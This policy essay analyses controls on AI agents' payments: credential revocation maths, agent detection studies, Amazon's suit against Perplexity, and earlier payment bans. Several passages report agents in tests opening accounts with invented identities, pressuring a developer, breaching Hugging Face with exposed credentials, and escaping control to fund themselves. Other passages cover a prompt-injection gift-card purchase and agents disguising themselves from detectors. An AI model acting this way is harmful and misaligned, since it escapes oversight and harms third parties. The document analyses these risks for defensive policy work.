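A company that runs a stablecoin wallet can refuse the next payment. In *Why agentic commerce needs wallets built for policy and auditability* (2026), Melvin Philips, an engineer at Lead Bank, recommends wallets that keep the signing keys (the secret codes that authorise payments) away from the agent. Such a wallet checks each payment against limits on the amount, recipient and timing, and the operator can pause it. A person who holds her own keys doesn't need a company to run her wallet, so the coin's issuer may be the only party that can freeze the money. FBT Gibbons describes these freezes as discretionary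 and separate from the payment itself. An instant payment may settle long before a court issues an order.

Some stablecoin payments also pass through a card network. MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payment company, offers a virtual Mastercard that takes stablecoins from the user's wallet when an agent buys something. According to The Paypers' *MoonPay launches MoonAgents Card for stablecoin payments*, the user must first pass an identity check and can withdraw the spending permission at any time. An agent that uses this card to spend stablecoins at ordinary shops therefore faces many of the same controls as one with a bank card, and it avoids them only where the seller accepts stablecoins directly.

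### How much spending survives a revocation

The effect of losing a designated credential depends on two quantities. Let *q* be the share of the agent's spending power that it holds on designated credentials, and let *s* be the share of the lost spending that it replaces by other routes. Revocation removes *q*, and the agent then recovers *qs*. The share it has left is:

1 − *q* + *qs* = 1 − *q*(1 − *s*)

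The table applies this to an agent that could spend $1,000 a day before the revocation. The values of *q* and *s* are illustrative because nobody has measured them for harmful agents.

| Case | *q* | *s* | Lost at first | Replaced | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a registered provider's agent malfunctions | 0.95 | 0.05 | $950 | $47.50 | $97.50, or about 10% |
| B: a user directs the agent to do harm | 0.95 | 0.8 | $950 | $760 | $810, or 81% |
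| C: no one controls the agent | 0.05 | 0.5 | $50 | $25 | $975, or 97.5% |

In case A, nobody helps the agent find another way to pay, so it loses most of its spending power. In case B, the user can hand over his other cards. He has the same high *q* as the law-abiding provider because a fraudster might well start with designated credentials if banks and shops approve them more readily. In case C, *s* is lower than in case B, but this hardly matters because the agent had so little on designated credentials to begin with.

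The share of spending power left after a revocation can never fall below *s*. Even if the fraudster in case B had held all his agent's spending power on designated credentials, he would still have 80% of it. Moving more payments onto designated credentials therefore does little against someone who can easily replace them. Lowering *s* would require his other banks to restrict his accounts too, which they could do without any law on designation.

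A mandate could change *q* a great deal in case A. Suppose a provider puts only 40% of its agents' spending power on tokens and the rest on users' card numbers. If *s* is 0.05, revocation would leave 62% of that spending power. If a mandate raised the tokens' share to 95%, revocation would leave about 10%. But a mandate would add nothing for a provider that already used only tokens.

The mandate could also change *s* in case A. If an agent keeps the card number as well as the token, it can still spend against the same credit limit after the token is revoked, so *s* is close to 1. A provider that obeyed the mandate would not keep the number.

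In case B, a mandate could have only a limited effect. If the man runs his own agent on ordinary cards, *q* is zero and there is nothing to revoke. Even if the law somehow pushed him to a commercial agent with *q* at 0.95, revocation would leave him with 81%.

In case C, a mandate can't raise *q* once the agent is out of anyone's control, but it might affect what the agent has when it escapes. If the agent came from a law-abiding provider, almost all its spending power might be in tokens. With *q* at 0.95 and *s* at 0.5, revocation would leave about 53% of that spending power instead of 97.5%. This is probably the best argument that a mandate could help against an uncontrolled agent. The argument weakens over time, since an agent that earns or steals money through other routes will depend less on its old tokens.

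The formula can be misleading because it counts every dollar equally. If an agent can no longer spend $950 a day on shoes but can still spend $50 a day on servers, it has lost 95% of its spending power, yet it can keep running.

### Why the overall share of designated payments doesn't reveal *q*

Suppose 990 harmless agents and 10 harmful ones each spend the same amount, and all the harmless agents but none of the harmful ones use designated credentials. Designated credentials then account for 99% of all spending, but *q* for the harmful agents is zero. A mandate that brought in more harmless agents would raise the overall share without reducing what the harmful ones could spend.

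The national designated share can also be much lower than *q*. If most agents in a country use ordinary cards but one provider's agents use only tokens, the national share may be 10%. If that provider's agents malfunction, *q* for them is close to 1. A regulator would learn more by asking each large provider which payment methods its agents can use than by watching the national figure.

OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet could raise the overall figure without much effect on danger. Every purchase made with it would count as designated, but these purchases are among the least likely to do harm because a person has just checked them. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase, then approves it with a fingerprint or similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The card network then issues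 a token for the purchase. So far, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use the wallet.

### Tests of whether models can obtain money and accounts

In case C, *s* depends partly on whether an AI model can get money and accounts without a willing owner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied this with RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

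AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at the early steps of obtaining computing power and money. They struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep access to them.

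These results make a very low *s* in case C hard to defend, but they don't show that it is 0.6. The 11 evaluations include tasks unrelated to payments, such as obtaining the files that contain a model, and are simplified versions of what an agent would have to do outside a test. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time, and it had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

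An agent would also have to complete several steps without anyone noticing. Suppose it needs four steps to replace its spending and has a 60% chance of completing each one. If the chances are independent, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts. With ten attempts, it would have roughly a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The 75% figure is probably too high, because a check that rejects an application once will often reject the next one for the same reason. Still, repeated attempts improve the agent's chances, so a bank needs to limit them as well as make each one difficult.

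AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and later models are more capable. The institute inadvertently produced some newer evidence in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action on the live internet. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 attempts with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both models opened accounts at online services, and Mythos 5 invented identities for some of the accounts.

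AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. An ordinary commercial agent would therefore be less likely to behave this way. The services involved, such as a code-sharing site, also require much less proof of identity than a bank does, so the incident is good evidence that agents can open accounts where checks are light, but weak evidence about bank accounts. One agent also sought help from a person, pressing a software developer to accept harmful code, but he refused.

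Theft and paid work are the most obvious ways for an agent to get money in case C, but neither the tests nor the incident measures them. An agent that can break into computers might steal payment details, and one that can do useful work might find customers who don't know or care that it is an AI. The reasonable range for *s* is therefore wide. This matters little when *q* is 0.05, because the agent keeps at least 95% of its spending power whatever *s* is. It matters much more for an agent that has only just escaped from a law-abiding provider.

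### Harm that costs nothing

A halt on payments can't prevent harm that doesn't require a payment. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems by using login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and by exploiting software flaws, according to OpenAI's technical report. Neither method costs money. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets.

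The agents also got into four accounts on four other services and used public tools for sharing code and taking screenshots, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* describes. They had no server bill to pay because they were running in OpenAI's own research environment. Blocking an agent's card would not have locked them out of those accounts or switched off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI did use a kind of revocation when it contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace the login credentials the agents had found.

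In AISI's incident, the agents opened accounts, sent emails and submitted code, all of which are usually free. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of a security alert. Like OpenAI, AISI controlled the computers its agents ran on, so it could stop them directly.

Both incidents involved agents in cybersecurity tests, whose operators had supplied the computing. They are a poor guide to how a shopping agent, or an agent that had to support itself, would behave. An uncontrolled agent on rented servers would have to keep paying the hosting company, so stopping its payments could eventually shut it down. But some people already get computing without paying for it. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, has said about one in six new accounts on popular AI platforms is fake (*Oszuści wzięli na celownik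 AI. Kradną tokeny. Eksperci alarmują „to już plaga”*). Criminal groups open the accounts to collect free trial allowances, which they use or resell.

Stripe blocked more than 3.3 million risky attempts to open accounts at eight AI companies in one month. Stripe sells the software that blocks them, so it benefits from publicity about the problem, but the number is too large to dismiss. It concerns people who exploit AI companies and isn't evidence that an AI agent has done the same. It does show that payment is not the only barrier for a determined actor seeking computing. For free trials, the better control is a check when someone opens the account.

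The problems US banks reported in October 2026 also mostly did not involve lost money. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that customers had given their agents banking passwords, and that in one type of incident an agent called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. The agents were largely following their users' instructions, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. A payment halt would be more useful if such agents started moving money on a large scale.

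### The value of delay, limits and a trail

Supporters of a mandate can accept all this and still argue that an imperfect control is worth having. They could say that a mandate would slow a harmful agent down, reduce how much it can spend before anyone notices, and give investigators a person to find.

The formula describes what happens after the agent has found new ways to pay, so it understates the benefit of delay. Suppose the man in case B needs two days to give his agent new cards. For those two days, *s* is zero and the agent can spend $50 a day instead of $1,000. After that it can spend $810 a day. If the police arrest him at the end of the second day, the revocation has cut the agent's spending from $2,000 to $100. If he stays free for 30 days, the agent spends $22,780 instead of $30,000, a cut of about a quarter.

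Delay is therefore most valuable when someone can use the time to take other action, such as shutting down the agent or arresting its user. The delay begins only once somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day. If the agents had been spending money, a payment halt that waited for OpenAI's discovery would not have stopped any spending in the first 11 days.

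Even a short delay in payment could shut down an agent that pays for its own servers. If it has $300 and owes its hosting company $500 on Friday, losing its usual way to pay on Wednesday may be enough to switch it off. But the delay would have no effect if the agent had already paid for a year of hosting. Hosting companies could make this control more effective by limiting how far ahead an unidentified customer can pay.

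Spending limits work before anyone has noticed a problem. Philips gives the example of an agent that keeps retrying a failed task and spends money on each attempt. A cap stops this without a decision by the bank. Caps on individual users do much less to protect society as a whole, though. If a faulty agent has a million users and each has a limit of $200, it could still spend $200 million. To contain such a failure, a card network would also need to limit the provider's total spending, which it could do only if it knew which payments came from that provider's agents. Designated credentials make this possible, unlike individually capped virtual cards that come from many issuers and have no common mark.

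Regulators may be able to encourage such limits without a new law. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many large US banks, gave its examiners a framework that puts "autonomous payment agents" in the highest risk tier, Mint reports. Examiners could use it to ask a bank how it limits and pauses the agents it knows about, but the framework would not reveal undeclared agents.

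The trail to a person is most useful against the fraudster in case B. An ordinary card would already give the police his name, but a designated credential could also let them identify which provider ran the agent and which of his payments it made. This could help if he claims the agent acted on its own, because a record of his instruction could show otherwise. If he expects this, he may avoid designated credentials, and the police would then have only his ordinary card records.

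In case C, the trail may lead to someone whose card the agent stole, or to someone who helped it without knowing what it was. That person can't switch the agent off, but the payment records may also show which hosting company the agent pays, and that company can switch it off. Investigators might therefore prefer to let a small payment go through and find the server, instead of blocking the card at once and losing the lead.

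## Whether merchants and banks can recognise an undeclared agent

Banks can refuse an agent's payments, and investigators can trace them, only if someone can tell which payments the agent made. If an agent declares itself, a shop can reliably check the declaration cryptographically. If it doesn't, the shop or bank has to infer from the visitor's behaviour and device whether it is an agent. Two university teams did this with very few errors on test websites in 2026. Real shops have a harder task, because nearly all the buyers who look like agents would be harmless.

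### Checking an agent that declares itself

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. One of them works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many websites, and the other at Google.

Suppose the shoe buyer's agent uses it. The agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other in a directory at a standard address on its website. When the agent requests a page from the shop, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the shop's address and an expiry time. It also tells the shop where to find the directory. The shop fetches the public key, rebuilds the text the agent should have signed, and checks the signature against it. An impostor without the private key can't produce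 a signature that passes. A signature copied from the agent's visit to another shop fails too, because it was made for that shop's address.

The signature proves only that the request came from whoever holds the key. A fraudster can register a web address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, so the shop also needs a list of providers it trusts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol supplies such a list, a registry of agents Visa has approved. The shop checks the signature as Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe, much as in Web Bot Auth, and also looks for the agent in the registry.

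An approved agent can send the shop three kinds of information, according to VentureBeat. The first identifies the agent as trusted and shows whether it is there to look up product details or to buy. The second concerns the consumer and lets the shop see whether she already has an account there. The third is payment data, which Visa makes optional. An agent could therefore prove its identity to the shop and then pay with the consumer's ordinary card. The shop would then know that an agent was buying, but her bank wouldn't.

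Signatures also don't show whether a genuine agent is doing what its user wants. If hidden text on a web page tricks a registered agent into buying gift cards, its requests still carry a valid signature. The signature helps afterwards, because the shop knows which provider to contact and which agents to block.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Meunier and Major presented their June 2026 version as informational and intended the August version to become a formal standard. Adoption is voluntary and patchy. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source tools Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't take part. As long as popular agents like these don't sign their requests, a shop can infer almost nothing from a missing signature about whether the visitor is a person, an honest agent or a harmful one.

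### What behaviour and devices reveal

People using a website move the pointer in curves, pause for different lengths of time between keystrokes, and scroll in long, uneven stretches. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, found that current agents do none of this convincingly. The pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked. Some agents pasted whole phrases at once, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

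The team built a test website where visitors could book a flight, shop, or post in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 visits in total. The team trained software on 80% of the visits and tested whether it could assign the rest to the right agent or to a person. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses a group's visits or wrongly assigns other visits to that group.

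| Information the software used | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Device and browser only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Device and browser signals, such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts, can expose an agent that runs on an unusual machine in a data centre, but an agent in the user's own browser has the same screen size, fonts and internet address as the user. Three of the seven agents looked identical by these signals when they ran on the same Mac.

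The perfect score with both kinds of signal probably overstates the method's accuracy. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on a handful of test machines or their providers' servers, so the software could partly learn to recognise the machines. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may have the same device signals in practice. The lower scores on unseen tasks may be less worrying than they look, because they include mistakes where the software confused one agent with another, which wouldn't matter to a shop that only wants to know whether its visitor is a person.

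A shop most needs to know how often the software mistakes a person for an agent. The test set included about 109 of the students' visits, and the software correctly identified all of them as people when it used both kinds of signal. With so few visits, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. Showing with reasonable confidence that it was below 1% would take about 300 visits by different people without a mistake.

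Undergraduates are also easy to tell apart from agents. People who dictate text, navigate by keyboard, or paste details from a password manager produce some of the same signals as an agent. A small sample of young, practised computer users like these students cannot show how often the software would mistake such people for agents.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reached a similar result in *Whose Agent Are You?* They also used details of how each visitor's software opens an encrypted connection and formats its requests. Their software distinguished six types of agent from one another, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy. That figure again comes from the researchers' own website and from agents whose traffic the software had already analysed.

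Detection may be too slow for checkout. After three requests from a visitor, the Massachusetts software had an F1 score of only just over 0.6. The Davis software needed about a minute of activity to approach its best score with both kinds of signal, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. A shop could wait until the end of the visit to decide, but an agent that opens a product page directly and checks out as a guest leaves less activity to analyse.

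Many shops will buy detection instead of building it. When Wang and colleagues enabled Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only Manus, an agent from Meta, failed to complete the tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests linked to Claude and Comet, but those requests came from the providers' servers, and the agents in the browser kept working. A shop that saw those blocks in its records might wrongly conclude it had kept the agents out. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

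None of the agents in either study was trying to hide. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents learn to behave more like people and detectors look for subtler differences. Ordinary improvements could also make agents harder to detect, since a provider may make its agent move and type more like a person to help it cope with awkward websites. Harmful agents have the most to gain from disguise, so a detector will probably do no better against them than against ordinary agents.

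### Asking for the person

Banks see none of this behaviour when an agent types a card number into a checkout form. But if the shop uses 3-D Secure, the bank can ask the cardholder for a code or a fingerprint when the device or the visit looks unusual.

This check establishes whether the cardholder will approve the payment, which is often more useful than establishing whether an agent is shopping. Suppose an undeclared agent tries to buy $900 boots and the bank's app asks the cardholder to confirm the shop and the price. If she refuses, the payment fails without the bank needing to know that software filled in the form. If she confirms after reading the details, the purchase would count as her own under the suggested statutory definition.

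Europe's rules on strong customer authentication make a check of this kind the default for online payments. For the payments they cover, the rules tie each approval to a specific amount and payee, so an agent can't use a code issued for one purchase to pay a different shop. US law has no such general requirement, and shops usually decide whether to use 3-D Secure.

The European rules let banks skip the check for many online payments of up to €30, and for larger ones that their software rates as low risk. A payment that an agent makes in the user's own browser may get that rating. When the bank does run the check, an agent that can read the user's text messages might enter the code without her involvement. A fingerprint or the bank's app is safer if the agent can't control the phone.

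How much the check helps depends on who is behind the agent:

- In case A, where a registered provider's agent malfunctions, the user can catch a wrong shop or amount, unless she approves requests by reflex.
- In case B, where a user directs the agent to do harm, he simply approves the payment.
- In case C, where no one controls the agent, a stolen card number is not enough at shops that ask for the cardholder. The agent would have to find a shop that doesn't ask, or a payment that qualifies for an exception.

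Authentication therefore protects better than detection against an uncontrolled agent with a stolen card, because the agent can't pass the check just by behaving like a person. But it also stops legitimate agents that shop while their users are asleep, unless the users have authenticated their instructions in advance through designated credentials.

### Why most flags would fall on harmless buyers

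Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful agents are rare. Suppose banks process 1,000,000 payments without an agent mark. Honest agents make 50,000, harmful agents make 50, and people make the rest. A detector flags 90% of agents' payments and 1% of people's payments. These numbers are invented, but the detector is a good one, since neither university study could show an error rate for people as low as 1%.

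Now suppose that 95% of the honest agents switch to designated credentials and the harmful agents stay undeclared. The detector no longer has to examine payments from the agents that switched, because those payments carry a mark.

| Payments flagged | Before honest agents declare | After 95% of them declare |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 45,000 | 2,250 |
| Harmful agents | 45 | 45 |
| People | 9,500 | 9,500 |
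| Total | 54,545 | 11,795 |
| Share that are harmful agents | About 1 in 1,200 | About 1 in 260 |

Once honest agents have declared themselves, a bank would have to review less than a quarter as many flagged payments to find the same 45 harmful agents. This supports the claim that declaration makes undeclared agents easier to spot.

But a flag alone can't justify refusing a payment. If banks refused every flagged payment, they would turn away about 260 harmless buyers for each harmful agent they stopped, and more than 200 of those buyers would be people. Even if every honest agent declared itself, just as many people would be flagged, and only about 1 flag in 210 would be for a harmful agent.

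To improve on that, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer people. If it flagged only 0.1% of them, and 95% of honest agents declared themselves, about 1 flag in 72 would be a harmful agent. That is much better, but refusing the other 71 would still be a mistake.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the detector catches harmful agents as easily as honest ones. If harmful agents disguised themselves and the detector caught only 10 of the 50, the disguise would cancel out the whole benefit of declaration. About 1 flag in 1,200 would be a harmful agent, even after 95% of honest agents had declared.

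Checking for repeated flags on the same card would remove some accidental errors. It would do little for a customer who always dictates her address, because the detector would probably flag her every time.

Asking a question is a better response to a flag than refusing the payment. The bank could ask the cardholder to approve the payment, and the shop could offer a declared agent a separate way to check out. If one flagged person in ten gave up when asked, 950 people would abandon a purchase instead of 9,500 being refused. The flag indicates only that software is being used, so the bank could also combine it with evidence that may indicate harm, such as a new account, a stolen-card report or a sudden series of payments to hosting companies.

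### What a shop gains by refusing

A shop that refuses a flagged buyer usually loses a sale. If it makes $20 on each order and receives all 11,795 flagged payments that remain after most honest agents have declared, refusing them would cost it about $236,000. If the 45 harmful agents pay with valid cards, the shop saves nothing by turning them away, even if they use what they buy to do harm elsewhere.

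A legal duty on merchants would change this calculation only if it carried a penalty. In the example, refusing every flagged buyer would save a merchant money only if the fine exceeded about $5,200 for each harmful agent served. If the authorities discovered only one in ten of these sales, the fine would have to exceed about $52,000. Merchants afraid of fines that large might turn away the 9,500 people along with the agents.

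The shop has more reason to act when it would bear the loss, as it often does when a thief's agent uses a stolen card number without authentication. If each such order costs the shop $100, refusing flagged orders makes financial sense when more than one in six is fraudulent. That is far above the fraud rate to expect among orders flagged only because software placed them. The shop would often do better to request 3-D Secure, which usually shifts the loss to the issuer. This protects the shop, but the fraudster in case B can still approve his own payments.

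Shops have a reason to look for stolen cards but little reason to look for harmful agents that pay for what they buy. Some large sellers work hard to keep agents out, but for other reasons.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon could have recognised and blocked the assistant if Perplexity had identified it in the line of text that browsers send to describe themselves, but Perplexity declined to do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

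On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered the site with its users' consent but without Amazon's authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order eight days later and cancelled it on 4 August.

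The appeals court reasoned that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person accessing the site. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of such browsers to prosecution.

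This distinguished Comet's case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier decision suggesting that platforms could use the same law to block outside agents. But the judges kept their ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, points out that this leaves the users' legal position uncertain.

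Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December, a judge had narrowed the new complaint but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The case remains unresolved.

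Amazon can sue a well-known company, and it can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, if it can tell which customers use an agent. Neither measure helps much against a harmful agent that Amazon hasn't noticed.

The August ruling may also make detection harder, because it may lead providers to build agents that communicate with websites from the user's own device. Ropes & Gray advise that such agents are less likely to break the federal computer fraud law. These agents are also among the hardest to recognise.

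### eBay's ban on buying agents

eBay has relied on its terms instead of a lawsuit. Its earlier user agreement prohibited robots in general, and a version that took effect on 20 February 2026 names AI agents. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the new clause, which covers "buy-for-me agents" and any automated process that tries to place orders "without human review", unless eBay has given permission.

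eBay has good reasons to worry about automated buying. A bot can bid or buy faster than a person, and a reseller could use many of them to take scarce goods. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* describes the ban as an attempt to prevent this.

But the wording about permission also lets eBay choose which agents to admit. eMarketer's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* notes that eBay was testing OpenAI's Operator agent as a partner and presumes that the ban doesn't apply to Operator. Operator can automate purchases too, so the ban appears to be about control as well as fairness to human buyers. Amazon may have a similar motive, since outside agents can ignore its sponsored products.

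eBay will also struggle to enforce the test of human review. It can see an order arrive, but not whether someone looked at the price on her screen first. An agent that declares itself is easy to refuse, while one that stays silent has to be caught by its behaviour.

An honest provider that expects a major shop to block its declared agents may leave out the identification, as Perplexity did. Sellers that want to find harmful agents would do better to admit declared ones on reasonable terms. In the worked example, if only half of the honest agents declared instead of 95%, about 1 flag in 710 would point to a harmful agent, compared with 1 in 260.

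## What earlier payment restrictions did to the activity they targeted

Governments and card networks have tried to stop gambling companies and sellers of counterfeit goods by cutting off their payments. Banks and shops can recognise these businesses much more easily than undeclared agents, whose payments they can rarely identify. The restrictions most affected sellers that depended on a few banks. They had less effect on buyers, the group a law on designated credentials would restrict, because many buyers could pay another way.

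### Britain's ban on gambling with credit cards

On 14 April 2020 the Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, stopped licensed gambling companies from accepting credit cards. It wanted to make gambling with borrowed money harder. Gamblers could still use debit cards, and could still use credit cards to buy lottery tickets in shops.

Card data made the ban on gambling with credit cards easy to apply. The first digits of a card number show what kind of card it is, so a gambling company could refuse credit cards at checkout. E-wallets such as PayPal also had to identify payments to gambling companies, and could do so using the merchant category code. This four-digit number in the payment request shows the seller's line of business, and the code for gambling is 7995. The Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* (2021) reports that credit card payments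 under that code fell to a very low level at a major bank. A few e-wallet payments went through at first because some gambling companies had the wrong code.

The effect on borrowing is less clear. The official evaluation, NatCen's *Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban*, used five rounds of a survey from before the ban and two from after it, along with interviews with 34 people, 20 of whom had gambled with a credit card. People with few or no gambling problems were more likely than those with moderate or severe problems to report less use of credit cards and borrowed money. Most gamblers said their borrowing hadn't changed.

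SBC News' *NatCen* (2024) said in its headline that Britain's ban on gambling with credit cards had no impact on high-risk gamblers. It quotes figures from the evaluation showing that 6% of gamblers had used a credit card to gamble in the year to March 2020 and 8% in the year to March 2021. These figures are weak evidence that the ban failed. The first survey asked only about credit cards in general, while the second also asked about indirect use, such as withdrawing cash on a credit card and gambling with it. Both surveys counted lottery tickets, which the ban allowed. The ban also began less than three weeks after Britain's first Covid lockdown started, and the lockdown changed how much people gambled and how much money they had. There was also no similar group of gamblers outside the ban for comparison.

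There is some evidence on how gamblers paid after the ban. Of 131 people who had gambled with a credit card before it, 49% said in the Commission's survey that because of the ban they now gambled with money they had, and 15% said they had switched to other borrowing. The bank saw no rise in cash withdrawals or transfers from credit cards. But a 52-year-old man said in an interview that he now moved money from his credit card to his current account and gambled with his debit card. The Commission accepts that it can't stop people from gambling with cash they withdraw on a credit card, because neither the gambling company nor the bank can trace the money from the card to the bet.

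The ban therefore stopped nearly all the payments it prohibited, but a determined gambler could get around it with one extra step.

### The US law on payments to gambling sites

The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 prohibited gambling businesses from accepting most payments for unlawful online bets. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules making banks and payment companies block such payments.

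Online gambling seemed to fall at once. According to MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half*, Nielsen found that visits to ten popular gambling sites dropped by 56% in October 2006, the month the president signed the law. The Poker Players Alliance's *[UIGEA] I-Gambling Declining among Young Adults in US* (2007) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which weekly online gambling among 18- to 22-year-olds fell from 5.8% in 2006 to 1.5% in 2007. It adds that people disagreed about whether the law caused the decline.

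In October 2006, only days after Congress passed the law against funding unlawful internet gambling, the gambling companies listed on the stock market stopped taking American customers. Walters's *On Second Thought…* puts the resulting losses on the London Stock Exchange at more than $7 billion. Bank blocking can't have caused the companies to leave, because the Federal Reserve and Treasury did not issue the blocking rules until November 2008, and their *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2009) then postponed the compliance date. The threat of prosecution was probably enough, since the companies had shareholders and executives to protect.

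Other companies had less to lose. The legal commentary site Gambling and the Law reports that poker players had to switch to privately owned sites that still took bets from Americans. The payment processor FirePay left the US market, but Neteller, the largest e-wallet, said it would wait to see the rules. The Nielsen figure may therefore overstate the fall in gambling, because it would count a player who moved to a site outside the ten as having stopped. Neither figure measures how much money Americans continued to bet.

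The rules are in eCFR's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling (Regulation GG)* (2008) and were still in force in July 2026. They let card companies comply by vetting the businesses they serve or by using the category codes sent with each authorisation request. For cheques and wire transfers, the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* lists the recipient's bank as the one with duties. That bank has the gambling company as a customer and can find out what it does, whereas the gambler's bank sees only a payment to a company it may never have heard of.

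### Closing the accounts of counterfeit sellers

The best evidence concerns sellers of counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines. In 2011 a University of California team led by Kirill Levchenko looked at nearly a billion web links from spam emails, identified the businesses behind them, and made test purchases to see which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). The team suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse payments to known spammers. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* notes that the team cited the restrictions on online gambling as a precedent.

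Companies that owned the copied brands soon tried something similar. They bought from the sellers' websites, found out which acquirer processed the payment, and complained to the card network. The network then told the acquirer to deal with the seller or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results in *Priceless*. Over two years, they attempted 676 purchases from 40 sales operations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The researchers also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints about merchant accounts, which sellers use to take card payments, so they could see what happened to a seller after a complaint.

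The table shows what happened to the researchers' next orders after a merchant account disappeared from their data.

| Next orders from the same seller | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Succeeded through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
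| None succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Accounts that disappeared | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints nearly always led to a seller losing its account, usually within 30 days, but medicine sellers mostly switched to another bank. The share of medicine sellers from which no later order succeeded was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. For software sellers, that share was about twice as high after a complaint, but the comparison rests on only 16 accounts.

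The software campaign did better because one large manufacturer pursued every seller and complained about each new account as soon as it opened. A bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble within weeks. One operation, OEMPay, told the people who advertised for it that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software operations had closed.

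The forum post exaggerated. Two operations kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and selling copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about copies of its products. Sellers of medicines found other ways around the rules. In 2010 almost 90% of their payments had the correct category code. After Visa classified those codes as high-risk in 2011, that share fell, and in the last two months of the study about 70% of payments had a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

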